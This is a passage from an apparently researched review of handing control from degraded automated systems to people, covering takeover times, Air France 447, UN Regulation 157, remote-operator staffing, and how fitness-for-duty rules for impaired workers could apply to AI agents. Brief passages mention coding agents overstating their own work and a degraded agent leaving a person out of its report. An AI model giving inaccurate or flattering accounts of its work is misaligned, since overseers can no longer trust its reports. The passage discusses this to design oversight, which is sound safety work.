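*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defines takeover time as the time from a warning or visible hazard to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The average was 2.72 seconds. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the slowest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so drivers had little reason to hurry.

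Many of the studies compared two conditions within the same experiment, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing different experiments.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer warning instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | Statistically significant |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | Statistically significant |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | Five or fewer studies |
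| Looking at a hands-free display | +0.29 s | Statistically significant |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Statistically significant |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer studies |

Holding a phone delays drivers in taking control much more than watching a film on a fixed screen does, probably because they have to put the phone down. Age had no consistent effect on the delay.

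Drivers given longer warnings respond more slowly at first because they use the time they have. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 25 studies in which drivers with three seconds of warning took 1.14 seconds on average and those with seven seconds took 3.04. The drivers with the longer warning still had more time left after taking over, about 4.0 seconds compared with 1.9. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) call this remaining time the "takeover buffer" in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles. They also report that short warnings tend to produce overreactions and poorer driving, so the 1.14-second average doesn't show that three seconds of warning is enough.

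Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, give this warning about the 129-study analysis and note that it measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. As a rough illustration, suppose drivers holding a phone take 3.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds, and the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About one driver in 120 would then need more than ten seconds, which is over 8,000 late takeovers in a million requests.

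Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues compare them with records of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, and calculate that those takeovers took 1.14 seconds on average. The difference may be due as much to the driver as to the setting, because a company's test driver is paid to watch the road, while an ordinary customer may be reading.

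### From the first response to stable control

Researchers disagree about when a takeover has happened. Some measure takeover time up to the moment the driver's hands and feet are in position. Liang and colleagues prefer to measure up to the first deliberate input, which studies commonly define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. They note that the time to get into position hardly varies between situations, probably because the movement is close to a reflex. A deliberate input is better evidence that the driver has begun to think, but it can meet the threshold and still be wrong, as when the driver steers in the wrong direction.

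Drivers take much longer to steer steadily. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, switched off the automation in a simulator and tracked how well drivers kept their position in the lane. The drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. At 30 m/s, a car covers more than a kilometre in that time. During those seconds, the driver may also have to avoid whatever made the agent ask for help, though unsteady steering is not necessarily dangerous and might not matter on an empty road.

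On Air France flight 447, a pilot took over very quickly, but the crew then completely lost control of the plane. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed probes of the Airbus A330, which was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The speed readings became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what happened next in its *Final Report* (2012). Within about two seconds, one of the two co-pilots in the cockpit announced that he had the controls, which would be an excellent takeover time in a simulator study. He then pulled the nose up. The plane climbed some 3,000 feet and stalled, meaning it lost so much speed that its wings no longer produced enough lift. The speed readings recovered after about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The plane hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot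 disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The BEA found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly the plane by hand at high altitude, or to deal with unreliable speed readings there. The plane had also become harder to fly, because the loss of speed data disabled the automatic protection that normally prevents a stall. The stall warning was also misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected it as invalid, and sounded again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection and had to work out the situation from instruments that seemed to contradict each other.

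A single accident can't show how often such handovers fail. The BEA also examined earlier flights in which other crews lost their speed readings and kept control. The faulty probes therefore did not make the crash inevitable, but the outcome then depended on a crew with no practice in that situation.

### The ten-second period in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h and the driver may do something else. When the driver must take over again, the system issues a "transition demand", which it must make more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not take over, the system must bring the car to a stop, but it may not normally begin doing so until ten seconds after the demand started.

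Ten seconds is nearly four times the average takeover time in the 129 studies, and a review of 17 studies, cited by Zhang and colleagues, concluded that ten seconds seems adequate. But it is only about a quarter of the time that drivers in Merat and colleagues' study needed before they could steer steadily. The regulation treats the handover as complete when the driver deactivates the system, for instance by steering firmly enough to override it, so a startled driver can end the ten-second period after one second, before understanding what is happening.

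The system waits ten seconds for the driver to take over, but the hazard may arrive sooner. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², the highest rate the regulation normally intends for this manoeuvre, so the demand must come at least 524 metres before the exit. For an unexpected event, such as a sudden storm or missing lane markings, the system only has to issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. After a severe failure, it may begin stopping the car immediately.

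A degraded agent has to keep driving while the car waits for the driver to take over. The regulation allows it to slow down during this time, but normally not to stop. If the driver never responds, the agent has to drive for ten seconds and then brake from 130 km/h for another nine, so a monitor has to raise the alarm about 19 seconds before the agent becomes unable to drive or brake. If a camera fogs over in five seconds, there isn't enough time for this, and the car has to slow down at once or rely on a fallback that does not use the camera.

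The process can take even longer if the driver is asleep. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless two separate signs, such as blinking and head movement, have shown otherwise in the last 30 seconds. It must then give a warning, and if nothing changes for 15 seconds, it must issue the demand. A manufacturer that used the full allowance at each stage could let 55 seconds or more pass before the car began to stop. The car must also switch off films and games on its own screens when it issues the demand, but it cannot switch off a phone in the driver's hand, which causes a longer delay.

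A car that stops in its lane can be hit from behind, so the UK government proposed a legal duty for drivers to respond to the demand in *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests*. That duty might influence a driver who is ignoring the demand, but would do little for one who is asleep or confused. These timings come from the version of the regulation that took effect in January 2023. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a United Nations working party sent a further supplement for a vote in June 2026.

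### Remote operators

A driverless taxi sends its requests for help to a remote centre. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, more than double the number a year earlier.

A remote operator starts with even less awareness than a driver who has been reading, because the operator can't feel the car braking, hasn't seen the last few minutes of road, and receives pictures after a delay. The fault may also affect the handover. If the cart's lens has fogged over, the operator's view is obscured too, and if the network has failed, the request never arrives. Remote help is therefore better suited to a vehicle that has already stopped or slowed down. For example, allowing a stationary taxi to drive around a parked lorry is much easier than steering it at speed.

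How many machines one person can look after depends on how long each machine can work unattended and how long each request takes. A common estimate, known as "fan-out", is

*N* = *T*(unattended) / *T*(help) + 1.

If a cart works for nine minutes between requests and each request takes one minute, a worker can in theory look after ten carts, but only with perfectly spaced requests and no breaks. If humid air cuts the time between requests to two minutes, the same worker can look after only three. A staffing level that works on normal days can therefore fail when one cause degrades many carts at once.

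Experiments support a lower limit than the formula gives. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. Their performance and awareness dropped significantly when they supervised 16 missiles instead of 8 or 12. The results suggested that performance declines once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time, which for the carts would mean seven per worker. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) included the time a drone spends waiting for attention in its capacity estimates. This reduced the estimated number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because operators took time to realise that a drone needed them. The numbers may not apply to robotaxis in traffic,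 which operate in different conditions from missiles and drones with planned routes, but waiting is a factor whenever vehicles share an operator.

Waiting times rise steeply as operators become busier. If requests arrive at random and take 30 seconds on average to handle, with the variation that standard queueing models assume, a lone operator who is busy 70% of the time keeps each request waiting for an average of 70 seconds. When the operator is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is four and a half minutes. In a centre that pools 40 operators, each busy 90% of the time, the average wait is only about three seconds, because someone is usually about to finish. The drawback of pooling is that the operator who answers has probably never dealt with that vehicle or street before.

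Pooling does not help when all the vehicles call at once. The same 40 operators can handle 80 requests a minute. Suppose a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights and demand rises to 120 a minute. The queue grows by 40 a minute, so the wait for an operator passes ten seconds after only 20 seconds. After ten minutes, 400 requests are waiting and a new one takes five minutes to reach an operator. If demand then drops to 40 a minute, the queue takes another ten minutes to clear. The surge may also grow, because taxis waiting at junctions block other taxis, which then ask for help too. A power cut in San Francisco caused a backlog of requests from Waymo's robotaxis.

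Keeping up with 120 requests a minute would take 60 operators, 40 of whom would be idle at the normal demand of 40 requests a minute. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If hundreds of taxis request help with the same problem, such as dark traffic lights, one person can answer for the whole fleet, provided that the answer is safe at every junction. Each vehicle also needs a safe way to wait, so that the fleet's safety doesn't depend on the remote centre's average response time.

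### Remedies

Earlier warnings are the most direct remedy, and drivers do better with seven seconds' warning than with three. But Liang and colleagues report that very long warnings bring little further improvement in safety, and that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. If the operator gets earlier warnings by lowering the monitor's alarm threshold, more of them will actually be false. Advance notice of a known problem doesn't require a lower threshold. For example, a car that receives a report of fog two kilometres ahead can tell the driver to put the phone away now and expect a request in about a minute. Adding sound or vibration to a visual signal is easier still, though the estimate of its effect rests on few studies.

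Gradual transfer would address the gap between a driver's first response at three seconds and steady steering at 35 seconds. The car could keep its distance from other traffic while the driver takes over the steering, and hand over the rest once the driver has settled. This suits a planned handover, or a fault that leaves some functions intact, as when the cameras have failed but the radar still measures the distance to the car in front. It is riskier when nobody knows which functions have degraded, because the agent might be acting on faulty information while it shares control. The car also has to show clearly which functions the driver now controls.

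To counter the loss of skill, Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. The co-pilots of Flight 447 had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude, which supports practising in the conditions where a takeover is likely. Simulators cannot be programmed with faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended that training for extreme situations teach general strategies rather than specific responses. In experiments, people's second takeover is about a second faster than their first, but this shows only that they respond faster to something they have just done, not how much skill they keep after six months. Operators also need more practice as automation improves, because a system that almost never fails gives them almost no experience of failure.

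Organisations that prefer a detailed takeover procedure may still need people to handle situations it doesn't cover. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in such situations. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to training, procedures and design more broadly. These measures often treat variation in how people work as a weakness, but few would succeed if people couldn't adapt.

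A handover summary, like the briefing doctors give each other about patients at the end of a shift, could shorten the time a person needs to understand the situation. It has to be very short, because reading 40 words at four words a second takes ten seconds, which is the whole waiting period in the lane-keeping regulation. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) examines a hypothetical air traffic control system that recommends landing sequences. A recommendation has no value if the controller needs too long to understand it, and after several such cases the controller may either ignore the system or follow it without understanding. The paper presents a method for finding such problems in a design and includes no experiment.

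The summary must also be accurate, and a degraded agent may be the worst source for it. The coding agents in Kaddour and colleagues' tests were badly overconfident about their own work, and an agent that has failed to see a person will leave that person out of its report. Building the summary from measurements and the monitor's alarm is safer than using the agent's own explanation. For the fogged cart, the summary might read, "Stopped in aisle 6. Camera range two metres. Area behind pallet not visible." This shows the worker where to look without guessing what is there. A trial should compare how often workers avoid a hidden hazard with and without a summary, rather than how quickly they act, because a worker who acts sooner may have trusted the summary instead of looking.

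## How impaired workers are tested, removed and returned to duty

A person who takes over from a degraded agent may be at least as impaired as the agent. For example, a warehouse worker at the end of a double shift may steer a cart worse than its own software would with a fogged camera lens. Employers have long had to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether a normally competent person is fit to work that day. Their fitness-for-duty rules therefore cover many of the questions an operator of AI agents faces, including who should judge a suspected decline and what has to happen before reinstatement.

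### How fatigue affects performance

Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, compared the effects of tiredness and alcohol on the same 40 people. In one session the participants stayed awake for 28 hours, and in another they drank alcohol every half hour until their blood alcohol reached about 0.10%. In both sessions they repeatedly did a computer task that tests hand-eye coordination. After 17 hours awake, which is midnight for someone who got up at 7 a.m., they performed about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol of 0.05%. After 24 hours, they performed about as badly as they did at 0.10%.

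These are averages for one simple task, so they don't measure how impaired a particular worker is. The participants also reached their seventeenth hour awake in the middle of the night, when people perform worse anyway, so the study can't fully separate the effect of being awake that long from the effect of the time of night.

The effects of losing a little sleep every night also accumulate. In *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) assigned 48 healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights, or to no sleep for three. Performance kept getting worse in those allowed six hours or less, and by the end it had declined as much as it does after up to two nights without sleep. The participants were mostly unaware of this decline. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first, then nearly levelled off, and did not clearly differ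 between the four-hour and six-hour groups.

An employer can measure a worker's alertness with the psychomotor vigilance test. Signals appear on a screen at unpredictable intervals, usually for ten minutes, and the worker presses a button at each one. The main score is the number of lapses, which are responses slower than half a second. Basner, Mollicone and Dinges (2011) shortened the test to three minutes and lowered the lapse threshold to 355 milliseconds, and it still detected sleep loss. Basner and Rubinstein (2011) then checked the shorter test against a realistic task. They kept 36 volunteers awake through a night and, every two hours, had them search simulated X-ray images of luggage for weapons. The number of lapses on the short test distinguished sessions in which volunteers detected weapons well, moderately well or poorly.

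This is fairly good evidence that the test detects sleepiness in a laboratory. It is weaker evidence that the test would prevent accidents at work, because volunteers don't lose a shift by failing and so have no reason to hide their tiredness. *Real World Experience In Fitness-For-Duty Testing* (Allen, Silverman and Itkonen, 1992) describes the difficulty of making a workplace test both reliable and quick enough to use every day. Normal reaction times vary between people, so an employer who applies one threshold to everyone may send home a rested but slow worker and pass a tired one with fast reflexes. Comparing each worker's results with their own earlier ones avoids some of these errors.

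### What the rules require

In the United States, Part 26 of the nuclear regulations covers workers at power plants, and Part 117 of the aviation regulations limits the hours of pilots on passenger airlines. Part 40 of the transport regulations sets out how employers test truck drivers, train crews, pilots and others in safety-sensitive jobs for drugs and alcohol. Separate rules for each industry set working hours. In Australia, the National Heavy Vehicle Regulator's *Regulatory Advice* is for everyone whose work affects truck safety, including office staff, since a tired scheduler may assign a driver to a vehicle the driver can't handle.

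| | US nuclear workers | US airline pilots | Other US transport workers | Australian truck industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 16 hours' work in 24, 26 in 48, and 72 in seven days | 8 or 9 hours' flying with a crew of two; no alcohol for 8 hours before duty | Vary by industry; truck drivers carrying goods may drive 11 hours within a 14-hour period | Truck drivers on standard hours may work 12 hours in 24 |
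| Reporting oneself unfit | A worker who declares fatigue gets an assessment or a break of at least 10 hours | Each pilot must affirm fitness before a flight | Truck drivers may not drive when too ill or tired to do so safely | Workers should be able to report unfitness without fear of reprisal |
| Observation by others | Trained observers; workers must report concerns about colleagues | Trained supervisors | Trained supervisors | Colleagues, outsiders and checks during the shift |
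| Testing for cause | Drug and alcohol tests, a fatigue assessment, or both | Drug and alcohol tests on reasonable suspicion | Drug and alcohol tests on reasonable suspicion | Recommended as one option |
| Removal before anyone establishes fault | Immediate if fitness is questionable | Immediate if a pilot reports being too tired; temporary at low alcohol readings | Temporary at low alcohol readings, but normally not for an unreviewed drug result | Different or reduced duties, where safe |
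| Return after a positive test | At least 14 days away, an expert assessment, negative tests, then 15 unannounced tests over three years | As for other transport workers | Assessment, treatment or education, a negative test, then at least six unannounced tests in a year | The guidance sets no fixed steps |

The Australian guidance is backed by law, because a business can be prosecuted for failing to manage a safety risk even if no crash occurs.

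Hour limits are easy to check, but they measure time at work, not fatigue. *§ 26.205 Work hours*, in eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, also requires nuclear workers to have a 10-hour break between shifts (8 hours in some cases) and a 34-hour break in every nine days. Someone who gets up an hour before a permitted 16-hour shift will have been awake for 17 hours when it ends. On Dawson and Reid's scale, that is equivalent on average to a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. eCFR's *§ 91.17 Alcohol or drugs* prohibits anyone from serving as aircraft crew at 0.04%. Workers who sleep only six hours in every 10-hour break can also stay within the limits, but become steadily more impaired, as Van Dongen and colleagues' participants did.

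Under eCFR's *§ 26.211 Fatigue assessments*, a nuclear plant operator may not conclude that a worker is fit solely because the worker has kept within the hour limits. The assessment must cover recent sleep loss, fatigue built up over a longer period, and the time of day.

### Who observes and who judges

Van Dongen and colleagues' results explain why employers can't rely on workers to report their own fatigue. Under the nuclear rules, a worker's statement that they are too tired is enough to trigger an assessment or a break, but a supervisor's suspicion stands even if the worker says they feel fine. eCFR's *§ 26.209 Self-declarations* (2008) is stricter for people who have permission to exceed the hour limits. If one of them declares that fatigue makes them unsafe, the employer must stop them from doing the covered work and give them at least 10 hours off before they resume it. They may do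 other duties in the meantime if an assessment finds them fit.

The rules also bar anyone who reports that a colleague looks drowsy from carrying out the resulting fatigue assessment. After an accident, the assessor cannot be someone who directed the work on site, assessed the same crew in the previous 24 hours, or approved any extra hours the crew was working. Each of these people would have a reason to conclude that fatigue played no part in the accident.

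Random drug and alcohol tests find people whom nobody suspects, but slowly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a nuclear plant to run at least half as many random tests each year as it has workers in the programme. A worker who has just been tested can be selected again at once, so at the minimum rate a given worker has about a 61% chance (e^−0.5) of not being tested in a year, and the average wait for a test is two years. Because the wait is so long, the tests work mainly by deterring people. They therefore have to be unpredictable, and the plant must also collect samples at weekends, at night and on holidays.

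Employers also check how often laboratories get test results wrong by sending them samples whose contents the employer already knows, without saying which ones they are. An operator could check a runtime monitor the same way, by feeding it recordings of known faults at random times while the agent is off duty.

### Removal without blame

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 26.77 Management actions regarding possible impairment* requires employers to remove a worker immediately if the worker appears impaired or their fitness is even questionable. Behaviour that suggests substance abuse leads to drug and alcohol tests, but a smell of alcohol with no other sign calls only for an alcohol test. If the employer is certain that fatigue alone is the cause, a fatigue assessment can replace the drug and alcohol tests.

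An employer can act on inconclusive evidence because removal is not a punishment. Under § 26.189, as published on FindLaw, a professional who finds no conclusive evidence of a violation, but a significant basis for concern that the worker may be impaired on duty, must find the worker unfit. That finding is not a violation and carries no sanction. The employer can therefore remove a worker who is ill, grieving or on a new medicine without proving misconduct.

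Aviation has a similar intermediate step. *You are in control*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that employees with an alcohol reading between 0.02 and 0.039 must temporarily stop safety-sensitive work, while a reading of 0.04 or more breaks the rule. Airlines share the responsibility, because under *Section 120.37* (2024) they may not let an employee continue that work if they know the employee has reached 0.04.

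The rules are more cautious about drug tests, because a positive result shows that someone has used a drug, not that they are impaired now. Part 40 generally prohibits transport employers from removing a worker because of a laboratory result that a medical review officer has not yet checked, unless the employer has a waiver. The officer, who is a doctor, may find that the worker has a valid prescription. The nuclear rules permit temporary removal after a positive initial test for marijuana or cocaine at the plant's own testing facility, but only if at least 85% of that facility's initial positives for the drug over the past year proved correct. The worker keeps full pay during the removal, and if the final result is negative, the employer must delete any record that could link the worker to the removal.

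This 85% is higher than the 20% switching threshold in the earlier cart example because removing the cart unnecessarily makes some pallets late, while removing a worker unnecessarily can damage a career. Keeping the worker's pay and record intact reduces that damage, which makes early removal easier to justify. It probably also makes workers more willing to report themselves, although the rules include no measurements of this.

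Impaired workers may stay on duty when nobody else can do the job. A nuclear worker who has declared fatigue may have to stay at their post until relief arrives if other safety rules require someone there. Part 26 normally bans alcohol for five hours before a scheduled shift, but according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, a plant that needs someone in an emergency may call them in even if they have drunk during those hours. If an assessment then suggests impairment, the plant must set conditions under which the person can work, and it may not punish them for having drunk during that period. As with the switching inequality, the reasoning is that an impaired expert under supervision may be safer than an empty control room.

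### Return to duty

The conditions for return depend on the cause of the impairment. A tired nuclear worker can come back after 10 hours off. If the employer wants them back sooner, it must assess them again and consider whether they need restrictions, such as having a colleague check their work. If a worker shows signs of impairment from something other than fatigue or substance abuse, the problem must be resolved and a qualified professional must find the worker fit before they return.

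A first confirmed positive drug or alcohol test leads to a much longer process:

1. The worker loses access for at least 14 days.
2. A substance abuse expert assesses the worker and draws up plans for treatment and follow-up tests.
3. The employer reviews the worker's history and obtains negative drug and alcohol tests in the 10 business days before restoring access.
4. The worker takes at least 15 unannounced tests over three years, with at least one in every quarter.

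A second positive test leads to a ban of at least five years, and trying to cheat on a test leads to a permanent ban. If the worker changes plants, the follow-up plan still applies.

More follow-up tests make a relapse more likely to be caught. Suppose a worker has relapsed but would test positive on only one random day in ten. That worker has a 21% chance (0.9 to the fifteenth power) of passing all 15 follow-up tests used in the nuclear industry, and a 53% chance of passing the six that Part 40 sets as a minimum for the first year. A substance abuse professional can order more than six tests and continue them for up to five years.

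The nuclear rules also bar both the employer and the worker from seeking a second determination of fitness from another professional, though the original professional can change the finding in light of new information. A similar rule should apply to machines, because repeated testing makes a faulty machine more likely to pass by chance. Under the 59-task reinstatement test described earlier, a cart that still fails 5% of its tasks has about a 5% chance of passing. If its operator can repeat the test up to ten times, the chance that it passes at least once is about 40%. An operator who wants another test should have to record what has changed since the last one.

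### The 2026 proposal

Some of the nuclear rules may soon change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), published in June, proposes to reduce what it calls unnecessary burden while keeping reasonable assurance of safety. The agency took comments until 27 July. In March, Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that officials expected to have the agency's revised rules ready by the 23 November deadline.

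According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rate of random testing would fall from 50% to 25% for plant employees who don't perform critical safety or security work, but stay at 50% for contractors and for employees who do. For the first group, the chance of going a year without a test would rise from 61% to 78%, and the average wait would rise from two years to four. The commission justifies the lower rate by saying that long-term records show fewer positive tests and fewer attempts to cheat in this group.

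The proposal would also let professionals carry out more assessments by video. For cases such as suspected fatigue or alcohol use, a trained person would still have to be in the room, because a camera can't detect the smell of alcohol. If an emergency such as a storm forced staff to stay on site, the plant could replace the normal hour limits with other fatigue controls for up to 60 days. This exception would apply when replacements can't reach the plant and staff are likely to be most tired, so its safety would depend on how good the other controls were. The proposal would also delete the rules for plants' own drug-testing facilities, including the 85% condition, because no plant uses one any more.

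### When shorter shifts move the risk elsewhere

Hospitals have tested the effect of taking tired staff off duty sooner. Junior doctors in the United States have traditionally worked some shifts of 24 hours or more. Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units*, compared that schedule with one that limited shifts to about 16 hours, in two units of one hospital. First-year doctors made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule (136 per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 100). However, the shorter schedule also spread the work over more doctors, so the result combines the effects of rest and extra staff.

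A larger trial, ROSTERS, found the opposite. In *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020), Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues randomised the order in which six children's intensive care units used the two kinds of schedule. The doctors made serious errors more often on the shorter shifts, at 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0. That is an increase of 23% in the raw rates and 53% in the trial's statistical model. Barger, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) found that the doctors worked fewer hours and slept more on the shorter schedule, so they were not more tired.

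Workload probably explains why doctors made more errors on the shorter schedule. Each doctor looked after an average of 8.8 patients on that schedule, 31% more than the 6.7 on the longer one. When Landrigan and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, the shorter schedule was no longer associated with more errors. This doesn't prove that workload caused the increase, because the trial did not assign workloads at random. The results also varied between hospitals, with errors rising in three units, falling in one and showing no clear change in two.

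Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 117 surgical training programmes either to keep the usual rules on shift length and time off between shifts or to drop them. All the programmes kept to an average of 80 hours a week. Among 138,691 patients, 9.1% died or had serious complications in programmes that dropped the rules and 9.0% in those that kept them. Longer shifts tire surgeons but let them stay with the same patient, and in this trial the two effects may have cancelled out. The result doesn't show that fatigue is harmless, because the weekly limit stayed in place and senior surgeons supervised the trainees.

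The same thing can happen in a fleet of machines. Suppose 40 carts share the work of a warehouse, and ten of them have degraded and fail 5% of their tasks while the other 30 fail 1%. The average failure rate is 2%. If the operator suspends the ten and leaves the workload unchanged, each remaining cart has a third more to do. If crowding and haste then raise their failure rate to 2.5%, the warehouse will have more failures than before. Unless the operator also cuts the workload, the suspension may do harm.

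Shorter shifts also mean more handovers, and information gets lost at each one. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports on a program that trained junior doctors in nine children's hospitals to hand over patients in a fixed order called I-PASS: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with plans for what might go wrong, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harmful events fell by 30%. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

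The study compared each hospital before and after the training, without a control group, so other improvements made during those months may account for some of the gain. Errors fell significantly in six of the nine hospitals. The study is still some of the best evidence that an organisation can make handovers safer without making them longer. Someone taking over a cart in ten seconds can't go through all five parts, but a remote operator who takes over a stopped vehicle usually can. The last part would be the easiest to add, because the operator only has to repeat the hazard back before the software releases the controls.

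### Which rules carry over to AI agents

| Rule for workers | Use for AI agents | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal on suspicion | Carries over well | The agent loses no pay or reputation, so the cost is mainly in the lost work and the transfer |
| Outside observers | Carry over well | The observer may be software that shares the agent's fault |
| Reporting oneself unfit | Only as a reason to stop | The operator can test whether the reports are accurate |
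| Fixed hour limits | Only where decline follows time or task length | The limit can apply to steps, heat or distance instead of hours |
| Staged return | Carries over well | Trials can run on a copy, and waiting does not repair software |
| Random tests of individuals | Partly | One copy can reveal a software fault in all of them |
| Privacy, pay and appeals | Mostly unnecessary for the agent | The people who report faults or appear in recordings still need protection |

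Of the rules for impaired workers, immediate removal is the easiest to apply to AI agents. An operator who sees a 20% chance that an AI-driven cart is impaired can suspend it without having to justify the decision to the cart. But the nuclear industry's exceptions for people who can't leave their posts are also relevant to machines, since an agent that keeps a power network stable may have to continue under restrictions until a fallback is ready.

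Outside observers are at least as important for AI agents as for people. The experiments with coding agents showed that an agent's confidence in its own work can be almost useless for telling good work from bad. The operator can adopt the one-way rule that the nuclear regulations apply to fatigue, treating the agent's report of a problem as a reason to stop and ignoring its report that all is well. The rules on who may assess whom carry over to agents too, because the engineers who released an update have a reason to blame the weather when carts start failing. Someone else should decide whether the update is at fault.

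Hour limits work for people because nearly everyone performs worse after enough time awake. Few machines decline so regularly. A 16-hour limit would not help with a lens that fogs up in a second, and it would idle a working cart for the rest of the day. Mittal found that on some tasks, a language-model agent's chance of success at each step stays roughly constant, so a break would not help. Where decline follows use, the operator can limit whatever causes it, such as the temperature of a processor, the distance driven since the last calibration, or the amount of old text in an agent's memory. The nuclear warning about hour limits applies to these limits too, because a cart still within its calibration interval may have hit a shelf this morning.

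A staged return has to depend on the cause of the problem rather than on a fixed period. Fourteen days away from work may give a person time to get help, but it won't fix a faulty update. For a machine, the stages would be a repair, a test in the conditions that caused the trouble, a period of restricted work, and then full duty with closer monitoring. Under the nuclear rules, workers who spend more than 30 days outside the fitness-for-duty programme lose their authorisation and must qualify again, which suggests that a cart stored for a month should be retested. A worker's follow-up plan also moves with them under these rules, and a cart's record of faults should likewise move with it to the next warehouse.

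An operator can also replay an agent's accident to find the cause, whereas an employer can't have a driver repeat the same shift after eight hours' sleep. Engineers can load the agent's software onto another computer, feed it the recorded camera images and see what it does, then repeat the run with last week's version. If the old version brakes and the new one doesn't, they have strong evidence that the update was responsible, and they can restore the old version the same day. They can also use simulation for tests that would endanger people in a warehouse, while the real cart is parked.

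A replayed recording shows what happened after the agent's actual decisions, so once the old version brakes, the later images no longer match what it would have seen. A copy of the software also lacks the cart's wet lens and worn wheels, so it may behave perfectly on the test computer while the cart remains unsafe. Reproducing an overload requires a record of when the data arrived as well as the data itself.

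A worse drawback of copying is that a replacement can have the same fault. An employer can call in someone else for a tired worker, but replacing one cart with another that runs the same faulty update achieves nothing. Human crews can also share a cause of impairment, such as a week of night shifts or a stomach bug from the canteen, but it seldom affects everyone equally at the same time.

Installing an update on a few carts first limits the number of tasks that fail after the monitor detects a problem. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 1% to 5%, each cart moves 30 pallets an hour, and the pooled CUSUM monitor needs about 160 tasks to raise the alarm. The alarm comes within a minute or so with 1,000 carts and after just over an hour with five, but about eight tasks fail before the alarm in both cases. If people then need another hour to confirm the cause and stop the carts, 1,000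 carts will fail 1,500 more tasks, while five will fail seven or eight.

Many of the rules for workers exist because workers have interests of their own. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't allow employers to use a drug-test sample for genetic tests without the donor's written permission. Employers must keep personal records confidential, and a worker accused of a violation can respond and have someone from outside the programme review the facts. By contrast, an operator can inspect an AI agent's memory and run any test on the agent without asking its permission.

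Dropping all of these rules would still be a mistake, because some of them also make decisions more accurate. An impartial review can reveal that a laboratory mixed up two samples, and it could also reveal that a monitor's camera was dirty. A technician who grounds a fleet on a suspicion also needs protection from an angry manager, just as a tired driver does. The recordings used for replay may show staff and passers-by, who do have privacy interests.

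### Waymo's test drivers

During some tests, the robotaxi company Waymo has a trained person sit behind the wheel and watch the automated system, ready to take over if its performance degrades. The company also needs safeguards in case that person becomes impaired. In *Waymo’s Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues trace this concern to trials in 2012 and 2013, when Waymo was still a project within Google.

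In those trials, employees who had not worked on the system used an early version that steered and kept its distance on freeways. They had two hours of training and knew that the system was experimental and that cameras were recording them. Some still used their phones or took their hands off the wheel for long periods, and a few fell asleep. By the end, every participant had been clearly inattentive at some point. Participants behaved incautiously in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes and in 11% of those shorter than 15.

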